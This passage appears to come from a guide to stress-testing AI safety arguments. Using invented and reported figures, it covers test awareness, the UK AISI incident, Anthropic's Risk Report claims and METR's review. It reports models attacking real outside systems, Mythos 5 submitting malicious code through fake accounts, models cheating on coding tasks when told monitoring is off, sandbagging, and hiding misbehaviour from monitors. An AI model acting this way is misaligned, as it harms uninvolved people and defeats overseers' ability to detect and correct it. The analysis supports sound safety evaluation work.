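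Disguising evaluations better can help, at least for a time. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a scaffold whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably tell from real deployment data. AISI got the opposite result with other models and scenarios, so evaluators need to repeat this check for every new model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

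### Use the E-value to compare two versions

Developers often claim that a new version behaves better than the old one. Suppose the old version misbehaves in 12% of test runs and the new one in 4%. The risk ratio is 3, so the E-value is

3 + √(3 × 2) = 5.4

Awareness could be a hidden factor strong enough to explain the whole difference. Imagine that the old version never recognises the test. The new version recognises it in 82% of runs and then misbehaves 2.2% of the time. In the other 18% it misbehaves 12% of the time, exactly like the old version. Its overall rate is

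0.18 × 12% + 0.82 × 2.2% = 4.0%

The new version misbehaves a third as often as the old one on the test, but it is no safer when it believes a situation is real. The old version fails to recognise the test about 5.4 times as often as the new one, and misbehaviour is about 5.4 times as common in runs where the model doesn't recognise the test as in runs where it does. The E-value comes from these two ratios.

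Awareness isn't a confounder in the causal sense, because it doesn't come before the change of version. Instead, the new version's training may have produced the awareness, which then changed the behaviour. The inequality behind the E-value still holds, because it uses only probabilities. Whatever caused the awareness, each version's overall rate of misbehaviour is an average of its rates in runs where it recognised the test and runs where it didn't, weighted by how common those runs are. The developer can therefore use the E-value without settling the causal question, but has to word the conclusion carefully. The new version did misbehave less on the test, but whether it would also misbehave less when it doesn't suspect a test remains open.

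Measuring how often a model recognises tests can sometimes rule out awareness as the full explanation for a drop in misbehaviour. For awareness alone to lower the rate from 12% to 4%, the new version would have to recognise at least two-thirds of runs as tests, even if it never misbehaved in those runs. If the old version also recognised some runs, the new one would have to recognise even more. With recognition at 43%, awareness alone could lower the rate only to 6.8%, which is 5.2 points of the 8-point drop.

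Sampling error weakens this argument. With 300 independent runs of each version, the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio has a lower limit of 1.59, which has an E-value of 2.6. Recognition in 37% of runs could bring that lower limit down to 1. A developer who measured recognition in 43% of runs could say that awareness probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, but couldn't rule it out with 95% confidence.

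### The UK AISI incident and its two readings

AISI and Anthropic faced this problem with real models in 2026. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cybersecurity evaluation. Agents had to solve a hacking challenge in a simulated network, and AISI had run the challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs.

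In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test, and created several fake accounts to press for its approval. The maintainer didn't accept the code, and AISI found no harm from it. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) adds that the instructions in this run mistakenly put the intended solution off limits. The rate of nine in 43 (21%) isn't an estimate of how often the model would do this for ordinary customers, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work.

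Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether other models would do the same. In each scenario, a model received a hacking challenge with a specified target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
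|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two zeros at the bottom mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might go ahead. AISI designed the test to measure behaviour, but for GPT-5.5 it at least partly measured ability.

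GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of its runs that its tools' responses were fabricated. AISI distinguishes this simulation awareness, which could make a test overestimate misbehaviour, from awareness of an alignment test, which could make a test underestimate it. However, a model's statement that its situation is simulated is weak evidence that it would behave better in a real one, because Mythos 5 called its targets simulated while it was attacking a real person.

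Anthropic and AISI both found that Anthropic's newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests improved alignment training may have contributed. In AISI's own report, Järviniemi and colleagues write that they "cannot confidently attribute" the improvement to better alignment, because the newer models were also much more aware of being tested. These positions are compatible, since Anthropic reportedly named a possible contributor and AISI did not rule out another explanation.

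The E-value argument can be used to calculate how often the newer models would have had to recognise that they were being tested for awareness alone to explain the fall. In that case, they and Mythos 5 must misbehave equally often in runs that they don't recognise as tests. For Mythos 5 that rate is at least 60%, assuming that recognising a test makes it more careful. For Opus 5 to misbehave in only 1% of all runs, it would have had to recognise at least 98.3% of them as tests. For Mythos 5.1 the figure is at least 99.5%. Sampling error could lower these figures by about two points, or by more if repeated runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike.

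Awareness therefore explains the whole fall only if the models recognised almost every test. The internal readings that cheema quotes for these newer models are far lower, between 32% and 36%. Even at 36%, awareness alone could not have brought the rate below 38%. But those readings come from Anthropic's own audits, and AISI's scenarios may have been easier to recognise. In AISI's research-sabotage scenarios, models could also identify a whole set of tests when asked. The evidence favours some real improvement, but it doesn't rule out that the models silently recognised nearly all the tests.

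Even a real improvement would not show that the rate is low in use. Opus 5.5 attempted no deliveries in 300 runs, which would normally give an upper bound of 1%. If it recognised 90% of the runs as tests, the other 30 runs give an upper bound of 10%.

The gap was smaller in Anthropic's experiments, which replayed the original incident without real internet access. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points, compared with 0% to 13% for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model. Awareness could explain a fall from 83% to 13% only if it was present in at least 84% of the newer model's replays. Anthropic acknowledged that the newer models continued from Mythos 5's context rather than their own, which could itself change their behaviour.

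### Change what the model believes about the test

To tell whether a model's behaviour comes from its alignment or from its awareness of being tested, an experiment has to change what the model believes about its situation and keep the task the same. Repeating the same test can't separate the two, because the model will recognise it again. Anthropic ran something close to such an experiment when it edited Mythos 5's earlier reasoning to note that the model's actions might harm real people. The model then began the attack in 13% of replays instead of 83%. This shows that the model's view of its situation matters a great deal, but the edit may also have worked as a reminder to be careful.

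Asking the model is no substitute for such an experiment. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary that Mythos 5 was working from, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. With more of this information, the model more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm someone and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs with all 16 pieces included. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An evaluator who relied on its answers would have expected much better behaviour.

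Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, try to change what a model believes. They needed models that hide misbehaviour when they expect to be watched, but none of the 13 openly available reasoning models they tested did so reliably. So they instructed two models to pursue a hidden goal only when unobserved, and used a third that Redwood Research had trained to seek reward. They then fine-tuned the models on invented documents that made one claim more believable, for example that a monitoring system had broken down.

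In one experiment, DeepSeek V3.1 attempted five programming tasks that honest code could not fully pass. With monitoring on, it cheated in none of 100 attempts, before or after fine-tuning. When a notice said that monitoring was off, it cheated in 16% of attempts before fine-tuning and 58% afterwards. The share of answers in which it believed the notice rose from 48% to 84%, and it never cheated when it doubted the notice. The rule of three applied to the 100 attempts without cheating gives an upper bound of 3% on the cheating rate, but the fine-tuned model cheated about twenty times as often as that when told that monitoring was off.

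The method can underestimate or overestimate hidden misbehaviour. Haroen and colleagues treat the gap between monitored and unmonitored behaviour as a lower bound, since some models may still not believe the claim. Finding no gap therefore doesn't show that a model would behave the same if it believed the claim. The fine-tuning can also change more than the belief. In another set of programming tasks, cheating by the model Kimi K2.6 under active monitoring rose from 3% to 32% after the fine-tuning, so some of the misbehaviour seen after training may have been a side effect. The fine-tuning often damaged the models' reasoning too, though an extra training step reduced the damage. Notices that the invented documents did not support produced only small increases in misbehaviour, which is some evidence that the method works mainly by changing what the models believe.

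The developer of the 520 prompts could use the same approach to train a research copy of the model to believe that the prompts come from ordinary users. If the copy believed this for 84% of the prompts and the judge still flagged nothing, only those 437 prompts would count, and the upper bound would be 0.69%. The claim would then hold even if the copy behaved perfectly on every prompt it still doubted. The developer would also need to show that the copy is otherwise like the released model, for instance by comparing the two models' answers on tasks where being watched should make no difference.

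## Test a whole safety argument when several assumptions fail together

Each limit in the register is valid only if every other assumption holds, but in practice several assumptions are likely to be slightly wrong at once. Suppose the developer finds that the 520 prompts have a design effect of 1.25, that the judge catches 80% of harmful answers, and that the weight ratio is 1.25, so some kind of request is 1.25 times as common in use as on the test. Each of these alone raises the upper bound from 0.577% to 0.72%, and any two together raise it to 0.90%. A developer who varied one assumption at a time, or even two, would report that the claim survives. All three together give

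0.577% × 1.25 × 1.25 / 0.8 = 1.13%

and the claim fails.

### One margin for all the assumptions

The safety margin of 1.73 has to cover every failure at once. The claim holds only if

design effect × weight ratio / detection rate ≤ 1.73

So the tipping point for each assumption depends on the others. The table gives the largest weight ratio at which the claim still holds, for different values of the other two parameters. The weight ratio can't be below 1, so where the formula gives a smaller value, the claim fails even if the test matches real use perfectly.

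| Detection rate | Design effect 1 | Design effect 1.25 | Design effect 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.73 | 1.39 | 1.16 |
| 90% | 1.56 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.11 | Claim fails |
| 70% | 1.21 | Claim fails | Claim fails |
| 60% | 1.04 | Claim fails | Claim fails |

If three assumptions share the margin equally, each can raise the bound by at most 20%, and if six share it, the limit for each is less than 10%. A larger test would help in this example. With the same three failures, the developer needs 586 clean answers instead of 300, so 66 more would restore the claim if they came from new families of prompts.

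Varying one assumption at a time leaves most combinations unexamined. Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni showed this geometrically in 2010. If each assumption's range is one side of a cube, with the original analysis at the centre, one-at-a-time changes never leave the largest ball that fits inside the cube. That ball fills 52% of the cube with three assumptions but only 0.25% with ten, and it excludes the corners, where all the assumptions fail together.

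The worst combination may be very unlikely, though. Suppose each of the three factors lies between 1 and 1.25, with all values equally likely on a logarithmic scale. Only 2.6% of combinations push the bound above 1% if the factors vary independently, compared with 18% if they rise and fall together. So the developer also needs to ask whether the assumptions tend to fail for the same reason.

Language could be such a reason. Suppose that 16% of the test prompts and 20% of real requests are in languages other than English, which gives a weight ratio of 1.25. The judge catches 90% of harmful answers in English and 40% in other languages. On planted outputs with the same mix of languages as the test, it catches 82%. Combining 82% with the weight ratio gives a bound of 0.88%, and the claim seems safe. But the weight ratio allows for all the harm being in the other languages, where the judge catches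 only 40% of it and the bound is 1.8%. The developer measured both parameters correctly but got the wrong answer by treating them as unrelated.

### Safeguards that share an assumption

For more dangerous systems, developers usually rely on several safeguards, so that harm occurs only if all fail. Suppose there are three and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail in 0.1% of cases (10% × 10% × 10%), well below a limit of 1%.

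Now suppose that all three safeguards work only if the model can't hide its intentions. If there is a 5% chance that it can, and all three then fail, the chance of a joint failure is

5% + 95% × 0.1% = 5.1%

The total passes 1% once the chance that the shared assumption is false exceeds about 0.9%, far less than 5%. A fourth safeguard that relies on the same assumption would lower the total only from 5.1% to 5.0%. If it instead worked even against a model that hides its intentions, and failed 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, the total would fall to 0.51%.

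Testing each safeguard separately can't reveal this problem. If the developer knows only that each one fails 10% of the time, all three could fail together anywhere from 0% to 10% of the time. Nuclear engineers handle the same uncertainty with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with its backups. In this example, all three safeguards fail together 1% of the time if about 9% of each one's failures have a shared cause. A developer with good records of past failures could check whether the share is that high.

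Testing the safeguards together can also help if the shared cause of failure, such as an unusual language, varies from case to case. By the rule of three, 300 independent attacks with no joint failure would put the joint failure rate below 1%. But a particular model's ability to hide its intentions doesn't vary between attacks, so running more attacks adds almost nothing if the model follows one strategy throughout the test.

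### Sobol indices

To find which doubtful assumption to investigate first, modellers often use Sobol indices, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol introduced in the early 1990s. They divide the variance of a result among the uncertain inputs. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, as in probabilistic bias analysis, and calculates two numbers for it:

first-order index = variance of the average result at each value of the input / total variance

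total index = average variance that remains when every other input is fixed / total variance

The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we knew the input's true value. The total index also includes the input's interactions with other inputs, so a large gap between the two indices means that the input matters mainly in combination with others.

For the 520 prompts, we keep the earlier ranges of 0.5 to 0.95 for the detection rate and 0.9 to 1.2 for the ratio of harm in use to harm on the test, and add a design effect between 1 and 1.6. We assume that the inputs are independent and that all values in each range are equally likely.

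| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 58% | 59% |
| Design effect | 29% | 31% |
| Harm in use / harm on the test | 11% | 12% |

The judge again ranks first, as it did when the developer varied two of these inputs one at a time. Interactions account for less than 2% of the variance, so varying inputs one at a time is enough to find the right priorities here, even though it led to the wrong conclusion about whether the claim holds.

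Suppose three independent safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and the result is 1 if all three fail and 0 otherwise. Each safeguard then has a first-order index of 0.9% and a total index of 90%. Learning that one safeguard has failed changes the expected result little, because the other two will probably work, but when those two have failed, the remaining safeguard determines the result. If we add the 5% chance that the shared assumption is false, that assumption alone accounts for 98% of the variance, so the developer should investigate it before improving any single safeguard.

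The indices measure variance, but the developer wants to know how likely the result is to cross a limit. The standard version also assumes that the inputs are independent, and any assumption that nobody included has an index of zero.

### Add up the doubts in a chain of reasoning

Most safety cases are written arguments with few measured rates, but their steps can also fail together. Suppose an argument has eight necessary steps, and reviewers are 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that every step holds is 0.95^8, or 66%. If nobody knows how the doubts are related, the reviewers can add the eight 5% doubts to get 40%, so the chance that every step holds is at least 60%. The logician Ernest Adams proved that the doubt in a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of the doubts in its premises. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby use this limit in Assurance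 2.0, their method for building safety cases.

When the steps of a safety argument form a chain, adding the doubts about each step gives a cautious estimate of the total doubt. The danger of underestimating it is greater when several lines of evidence support one conclusion, because analysts then multiply the doubts, and the product is reassuring only if the lines don't share a weakness.

Even a sound calculation of this kind doesn't give the probability that the system is safe. A system can be safe although the argument for its safety is wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out the relationship in 2010, in a paper about very unlikely catastrophes:

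P(catastrophe) = P(argument sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the total chance of catastrophe is about one in 10,000. Almost all of that comes from the possible flaw, so refining the one-in-a-million figure would be a waste of effort.

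Some researchers distrust such numbers altogether. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and showed that they could give implausible results. The numbers are still useful for finding out which doubts matter, even if nobody should believe the final percentage. The analyst can look for shared doubts in five steps:

1. Write the conclusion as a formula or a chain of claims.
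2. For each claim, ask what would make its evidence misleading.
3. Mark every answer that appears under more than one claim.
4. Suppose that one of the marked answers is true, and re-estimate all the affected claims at once.
5. Find how likely it would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

### The eight claims in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains an argument explicit enough to analyse in this way. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal system that was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, escaping the company's control and undermining decisions in major governments.

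The argument divides the expected harm through these pathways into three parts:

covered risk = risk from known misalignment + risk from unknown pervasive misalignment + risk from unknown context-dependent misalignment

Misalignment is known if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. It is pervasive if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it, and context-dependent if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. Each part is then a product:

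risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz calls these formulas accounting identities. They are true by definition, so the whole case rests on eight claims about the quantities in them. The table also shows how much each claim relies on Claim 1.

| Claim | What it covers | Reliance on Claim 1 |
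|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | No term in the formula | |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Harm from known misalignment | Partial: Anthropic has seen no hidden motive behind the known misbehaviour |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Probability of pervasive misalignment | Heavy: Anthropic would have seen signs of it |
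| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Probability and harm for this kind | Partial: similar evidence, plus the difficulty of carrying out a catastrophe |
| 5. Mitigation is likely for known and context-dependent misalignment | Share of harm prevented | Heavy: someone would notice at least one attempt |
| 6. Mitigation is somewhat likely for unknown pervasive misalignment | Share of harm prevented | Heavy: the misalignment has already escaped notice |
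| 7. Threat modelling is sufficient | Harm through other pathways | Partial: Anthropic expects to detect some threats before they cause harm |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Harm from people or models who plant misalignment | Partial: a planted flaw would have to escape detection, but the argument also relies on people's motives |

Covert capabilities are abilities that would let a model deliberately defeat the oversight Anthropic relies on. According to Mowshowitz, the evidence for Claim 1 is that the models are bad at reasoning without writing down their steps, omitting things from their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. But the formula has no separate term for Claim 1, so an analyst who varied the probabilities, harms and prevented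 shares one at a time would never test it directly.

### What changes if models can hide misbehaviour

Claim 3 has the strongest wording of the eight, but none of the four arguments for it is as strong. Anthropic says that the alignment assessment and experience with earlier models each make unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely", and that the specific training of these models and experiments with deliberately adversarial training each make it "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic concludes from the four arguments together that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

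That step is reasonable if the four arguments are at least partly independent. Suppose the odds of pervasive misalignment start out even and each argument divides them by three. Four independent arguments divide the odds by 81, which leaves a probability of 1.2%. But if there is a 10% chance that a misaligned model could hide from all four kinds of evidence, the evidence divides the odds by only nine, which leaves a probability of 10%.

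If Claim 1 is false, misalignment is both more likely and harder to stop. The table uses invented numbers for the pervasive part of the risk and treats the harm as a single catastrophe.

| | Claim 1 true (90% likely) | Claim 1 false (10% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of pervasive misalignment | 3% | 15% |
| Chance that nobody prevents the catastrophe | 30% | 90% |
| Risk | 0.9% | 13.5% |

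The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.9% + 0.1 × 13.5%, or 2.2%. An analyst who estimated the two factors separately would multiply the average probability of misalignment, 4.2%, by the average chance of no prevention, 36%, and get 1.5%. That figure is too low because misalignment is likely in the same situations in which prevention is unlikely.

Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to Claim 6. He argues that Anthropic would be unlikely to have mitigated pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. With the invented numbers, learning that the model is pervasively misaligned raises the chance that Claim 1 is false from 10% to 36%, and the chance that nobody prevents the catastrophe to 51%. Anthropic says only that mitigation is "somewhat likely" in this case, so the objection weakens the claim without clearly refuting it.

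Part of Claim 5 relies on repetition. Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause a catastrophe from inside the company would probably need many attempts, many of them where someone is watching, and that Anthropic would notice at least one and respond. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of being noticed, the chance that 20 attempts all go unnoticed is only 1.2%. But if there is a 10% chance that the model has a method nobody can detect, that figure rises to 11%, and more attempts can't bring it below 10%.

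Mowshowitz also questions the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. The context that triggers misalignment could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Such a model might behave badly across most real work, and its misalignment might still look context-dependent to testers. The risk would then fall under Claim 4, which Anthropic holds with less confidence than Claim 3.

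Like every register, Claim 7 may leave something out. Mowshowitz finds the eight pathways useful but says ruling them out doesn't rule out everything else. Anthropic chose them and planned its defences with them in mind, so its success against them is weaker evidence that it could handle a threat it didn't foresee.

### Why the rating moved from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic lists four limitations of its own argument:

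- The models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Relevant capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.
- Evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

These four limitations are related. A model that recognises tests could underperform on those that measure covert capabilities, so test awareness makes undetected covert capabilities more likely. Either limitation would make context-dependent misalignment harder to find. A sudden change with scale would also weaken the argument from earlier models. Someone who gave each limitation a small probability and considered it alone would underestimate the chance that several claims are wrong together.

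Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but raised the rating to "low" because it had become less certain, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, all during evaluations built by the same partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic disclosed three cases in July. Its first search missed the fourth, from January, which it found in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

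The incidents are relevant to claims of the form "we would have noticed". Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic ran an evaluation about 141,000 times with unintended internet access and didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted a review. If a company can overlook misbehaviour that nobody was hiding, its failure to see hidden misbehaviour is weaker evidence that there is none. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity, which strengthens that evidence somewhat. The incidents don't show that the models can hide anything, and none of the eight pathways is specifically about cyberattacks.

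In the terms of Ord and his colleagues, Anthropic increased its estimate of the chance that the argument is flawed. That is sensible, but the size of the increase is hard to judge. Mowshowitz doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions, and without numbers nobody can calculate how much doubt about Claim 1 would change the rating. He also notices that, under Claim 8, the risk from engineered misalignment is "low". The overall risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so it couldn't have been "very low" even if every other argument had succeeded. He would lean towards "medium".

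### METR's review and the argument from limited ability

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026. Their best guess, in agreement with Anthropic, was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have come to light. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

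The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but made no redactions. METR says its conclusions did not change while Anthropic reviewed the text.

METR therefore accepts Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it. There is no contradiction in this, because the risk depends on two things:

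risk = chance that the model is dangerously misaligned and unnoticed × chance that it could then cause a catastrophe

Anthropic mostly argues that the first factor is small, although part of Claim 4 concerns the second factor. METR relies on the second. The next table uses invented numbers. In it, a reader who accepts Anthropic's argument puts the first factor at 1%, and a reader who thinks the evidence can't rule out misalignment puts it at 30%.

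| Chance that a misaligned model could succeed | Risk if Anthropic's argument is right | Risk if misalignment can't be ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 3.3% | 0.03% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 30% | 0.3% | 9% |

With a limit of 1%, both readers would accept the weakest model, in the first row, even though they disagree about alignment. Once the chance of success passes 3.3%, whether the model is acceptable depends on which reader is right about alignment. So if a reviewer agrees that one model is safe, that is poor evidence that the developer's argument will work for the next model. METR had reached a similar verdict on Opus 4 in 2025, also citing limited capabilities.

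The two factors are also linked, because hiding misbehaviour takes ability. A model that is better at causing a catastrophe will probably also be better at avoiding notice, so Claim 1 becomes less likely to hold as the argument from limited ability weakens. If the next model in the illustration raised the chance of success from 1% to 10% and the chance of unnoticed misalignment from 1% to 5%, the risk would rise fiftyfold, from 0.01% to 0.5%. An analysis that changed only one factor would have shown a tenfold or fivefold increase.

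METR's argument also needs measurements of ability that weak elicitation or sandbagging hasn't distorted. In METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. These differ from the ability to cause a catastrophe unnoticed, but several of Anthropic's pathways involve AI research. A developer whose case depends on limited ability should state in advance the test result at which it will stop relying on that argument, and set it low enough to allow for ability that the tests miss. In the illustration, if tests reveal only half of a model's chance of success, that threshold falls from a measured 3.3% to 1.7%.

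## Report the analysis and judge someone else's

A sensitivity analysis is useful to other people only if they can see where its judgements enter. A report on one should contain:

1. the exact claim, including the system, the users, the period and the definition of harm
2. the load-bearing assumptions
3. the tipping point of each sensitivity parameter when the other assumptions hold
4. a plausible range for each parameter, with its source
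5. the result when several parameters take bad values together
6. what the developer will do if a range crosses its tipping point.

The tipping point and the range belong in separate columns because anyone can check the tipping point with a calculator, while the range is a judgement. A reader who rejects the developer's range can then still compare the tipping point with a range they think is better.

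If the developer withholds evidence, the report should also explain how much that matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states in one sentence that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to the conclusions.

### A one-page report for the 520 prompts

The next table completes the running example with invented measurements. The claim, taken from the register, is that fewer than 1% of all answers this version gives on the public chat service in the three months after release will be harmful under the written definition. The data team has found no copies of the prompts in the training data, which closes that row of the register.

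| Assumption | The claim fails when | Plausible range | Source of the range | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge catches harm | Detection rate is below 58% | 80% to 94% | The judge flagged 88 of 100 planted outputs | Passes alone |
| The prompts are independent | Design effect is above 1.73 | 1 to 1.6 | Estimates by the people who wrote the templates | Passes alone |
| The prompts resemble real use | Harm rate in use is above 1.73 times the rate on the test | 0.9 to 1.2 times | Five assessors, asked separately | Passes alone |
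| The definition covers the harms that matter | Harms outside it exceed 0.42% of answers | 0% to 0.1% | Specialists read 3,000 answers from an earlier version and found none | Passes alone |
| All four together | Upper bound is above 1% | 0.55% to 1.5% | Best and worst ends of the four ranges | Run 280 more prompts |
| The model behaves the same when nobody is testing it | It recognises more than 42% of the prompts and is never harmful on those | 5% to 60% recognised | Written remarks (low end), direct questions (high end) | Limited release first |

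Each of the first four ranges stays on the safe side of its tipping point, but at their worst ends together they give

0.577% × 1.6 × 1.2 / 0.8 + 0.1% = 1.5%

With 800 clean answers instead of 520, the same calculation gives 1.0%. The developer therefore needs 280 more, ten from each of 28 new families, and a single flagged answer would reopen the question.

More prompts wouldn't help with the last row if the model recognises them too. The developer can instead open the service to a small share of users and have people read a random sample of the answers, one per user. If the readers catch 90% of harmful answers and find none in a sample of 334, the upper bound is 1%. Reading the sample takes about 17 hours. The model might mistake some of these users for testers, but it would probably keep doing so after a full release. However, some users get the model before anyone has shown that it meets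 the limit. That may be acceptable for a chat service whose typical failure is a bad answer, but not for a system that could cause a catastrophe with one action.

### Where a plausible range comes from

The ranges have to come from outside the test results. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* explains that researchers have to specify them in advance, usually from validation studies, which compare a measurement with the truth. The planted outputs serve as the judge's validation study. The judge flagged 88 of 100, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 94% for the share of planted outputs it catches.

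The developer can also plant a whole model by giving the evaluators a version known to answer harmfully 2% of the time, without telling them which version it is. If they detect 88% of harmful answers, they should find none in 520 independent prompts only about once in 10,000 tests. If they do find none, something is wrong with the procedure, even if every row of the table looks fine.

When nobody can plant failures, the next best source is the measured size of similar errors elsewhere. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis* describes assessors who judged how far flaws in medical trials had distorted the results. Those who saw how large such distortions had been in other trials usually gave narrower ranges than those who didn't, and none of them went outside the measured distribution. The comparison is rough because the groups contained different people. The narrower ranges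 are an improvement only if the other trials were similar.

Experts can fill the remaining gaps if someone questions them carefully. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, assessors mark a range that they think is twice as likely to contain the true value as to miss it, which makes it a 67% range. The method uses 67% because people judge moderate certainty better than high certainty. Doubling the width gives roughly a 95% range if the uncertainty follows a bell curve. In the running example, the five assessors' combined 67% range for the harm ratio was 0.97 to 1.12, and doubling its width gives 0.9 to 1.2.

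The assessors should discuss the arguments before giving their estimates, but without mentioning numbers, so that nobody anchors the others with a figure. *Dietary energy density and adiposity* reports meetings at which five assessors discussed each study's flaws in words, then wrote down their ranges independently. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* adds that experts can start with their highest and lowest plausible values and revise them later, and that outside experts should review the result.

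Some parameters mean little to subject experts. *Quantitative bias analyses to address measurement error in time-to-event endpoints* recommends using simulations to translate what experts do know into the parameters the analysis needs, but sometimes simple algebra is enough. For example, the people who wrote the templates can't estimate a design effect directly, but they can guess how often a model that fails one prompt would also fail another from the same family. If they answer "at most one time in 15" and failures are rare, r is at most about 0.067, and the design effect for families of ten is at most 1.6.

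All of this has to happen before anyone runs the 520 prompts. A developer who already has a clean test and knows that the claim holds for any detection rate of at least 58% can easily persuade itself that 60% is the lowest plausible value.

### Who should set the range

The developer knows the system best but also gains most from a narrow range, so it makes sense for the developer to supply the evidence and for someone with no stake in the release to set the range. If they disagree, the report should show both ranges.

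An outsider might well reject the table's range of 0.9 to 1.2 as too narrow, because the forecasts that Williams and colleagues made at OpenAI were typically off by a factor of 1.75, just past the tipping point. The developer could reply that those forecasts were for single types of misbehaviour, whose rates fluctuate more than an overall harm rate. The two sides could settle this by checking how far the overall rate was from the forecast at earlier releases.

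Outside assessors can have conflicts of interest too. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. These disclosures let readers take the conflicts into account, but METR still depends on the companies it assesses. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

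Auditors and developers can also arrange access so that neither has to trust the other completely. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an audit in which AVERI tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google couldn't see, without access to the model's weights. Hiding the prompts stops a developer from tuning a model to the test. The audit doesn't help the public much, because Google received a confidential report and nobody published a safety score.

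### What authors concluded from their E-values

Medical researchers have reported E-values long enough for us to see how authors interpret their own sensitivity analyses. Blum and colleagues found 87 papers with E-values. Authors concluded in only 14 of them that hidden confounding probably threatened any of their main conclusions. They judged confounding unlikely to matter for 348 of the 516 E-values and likely to matter for 43, and did not comment on the other 125.

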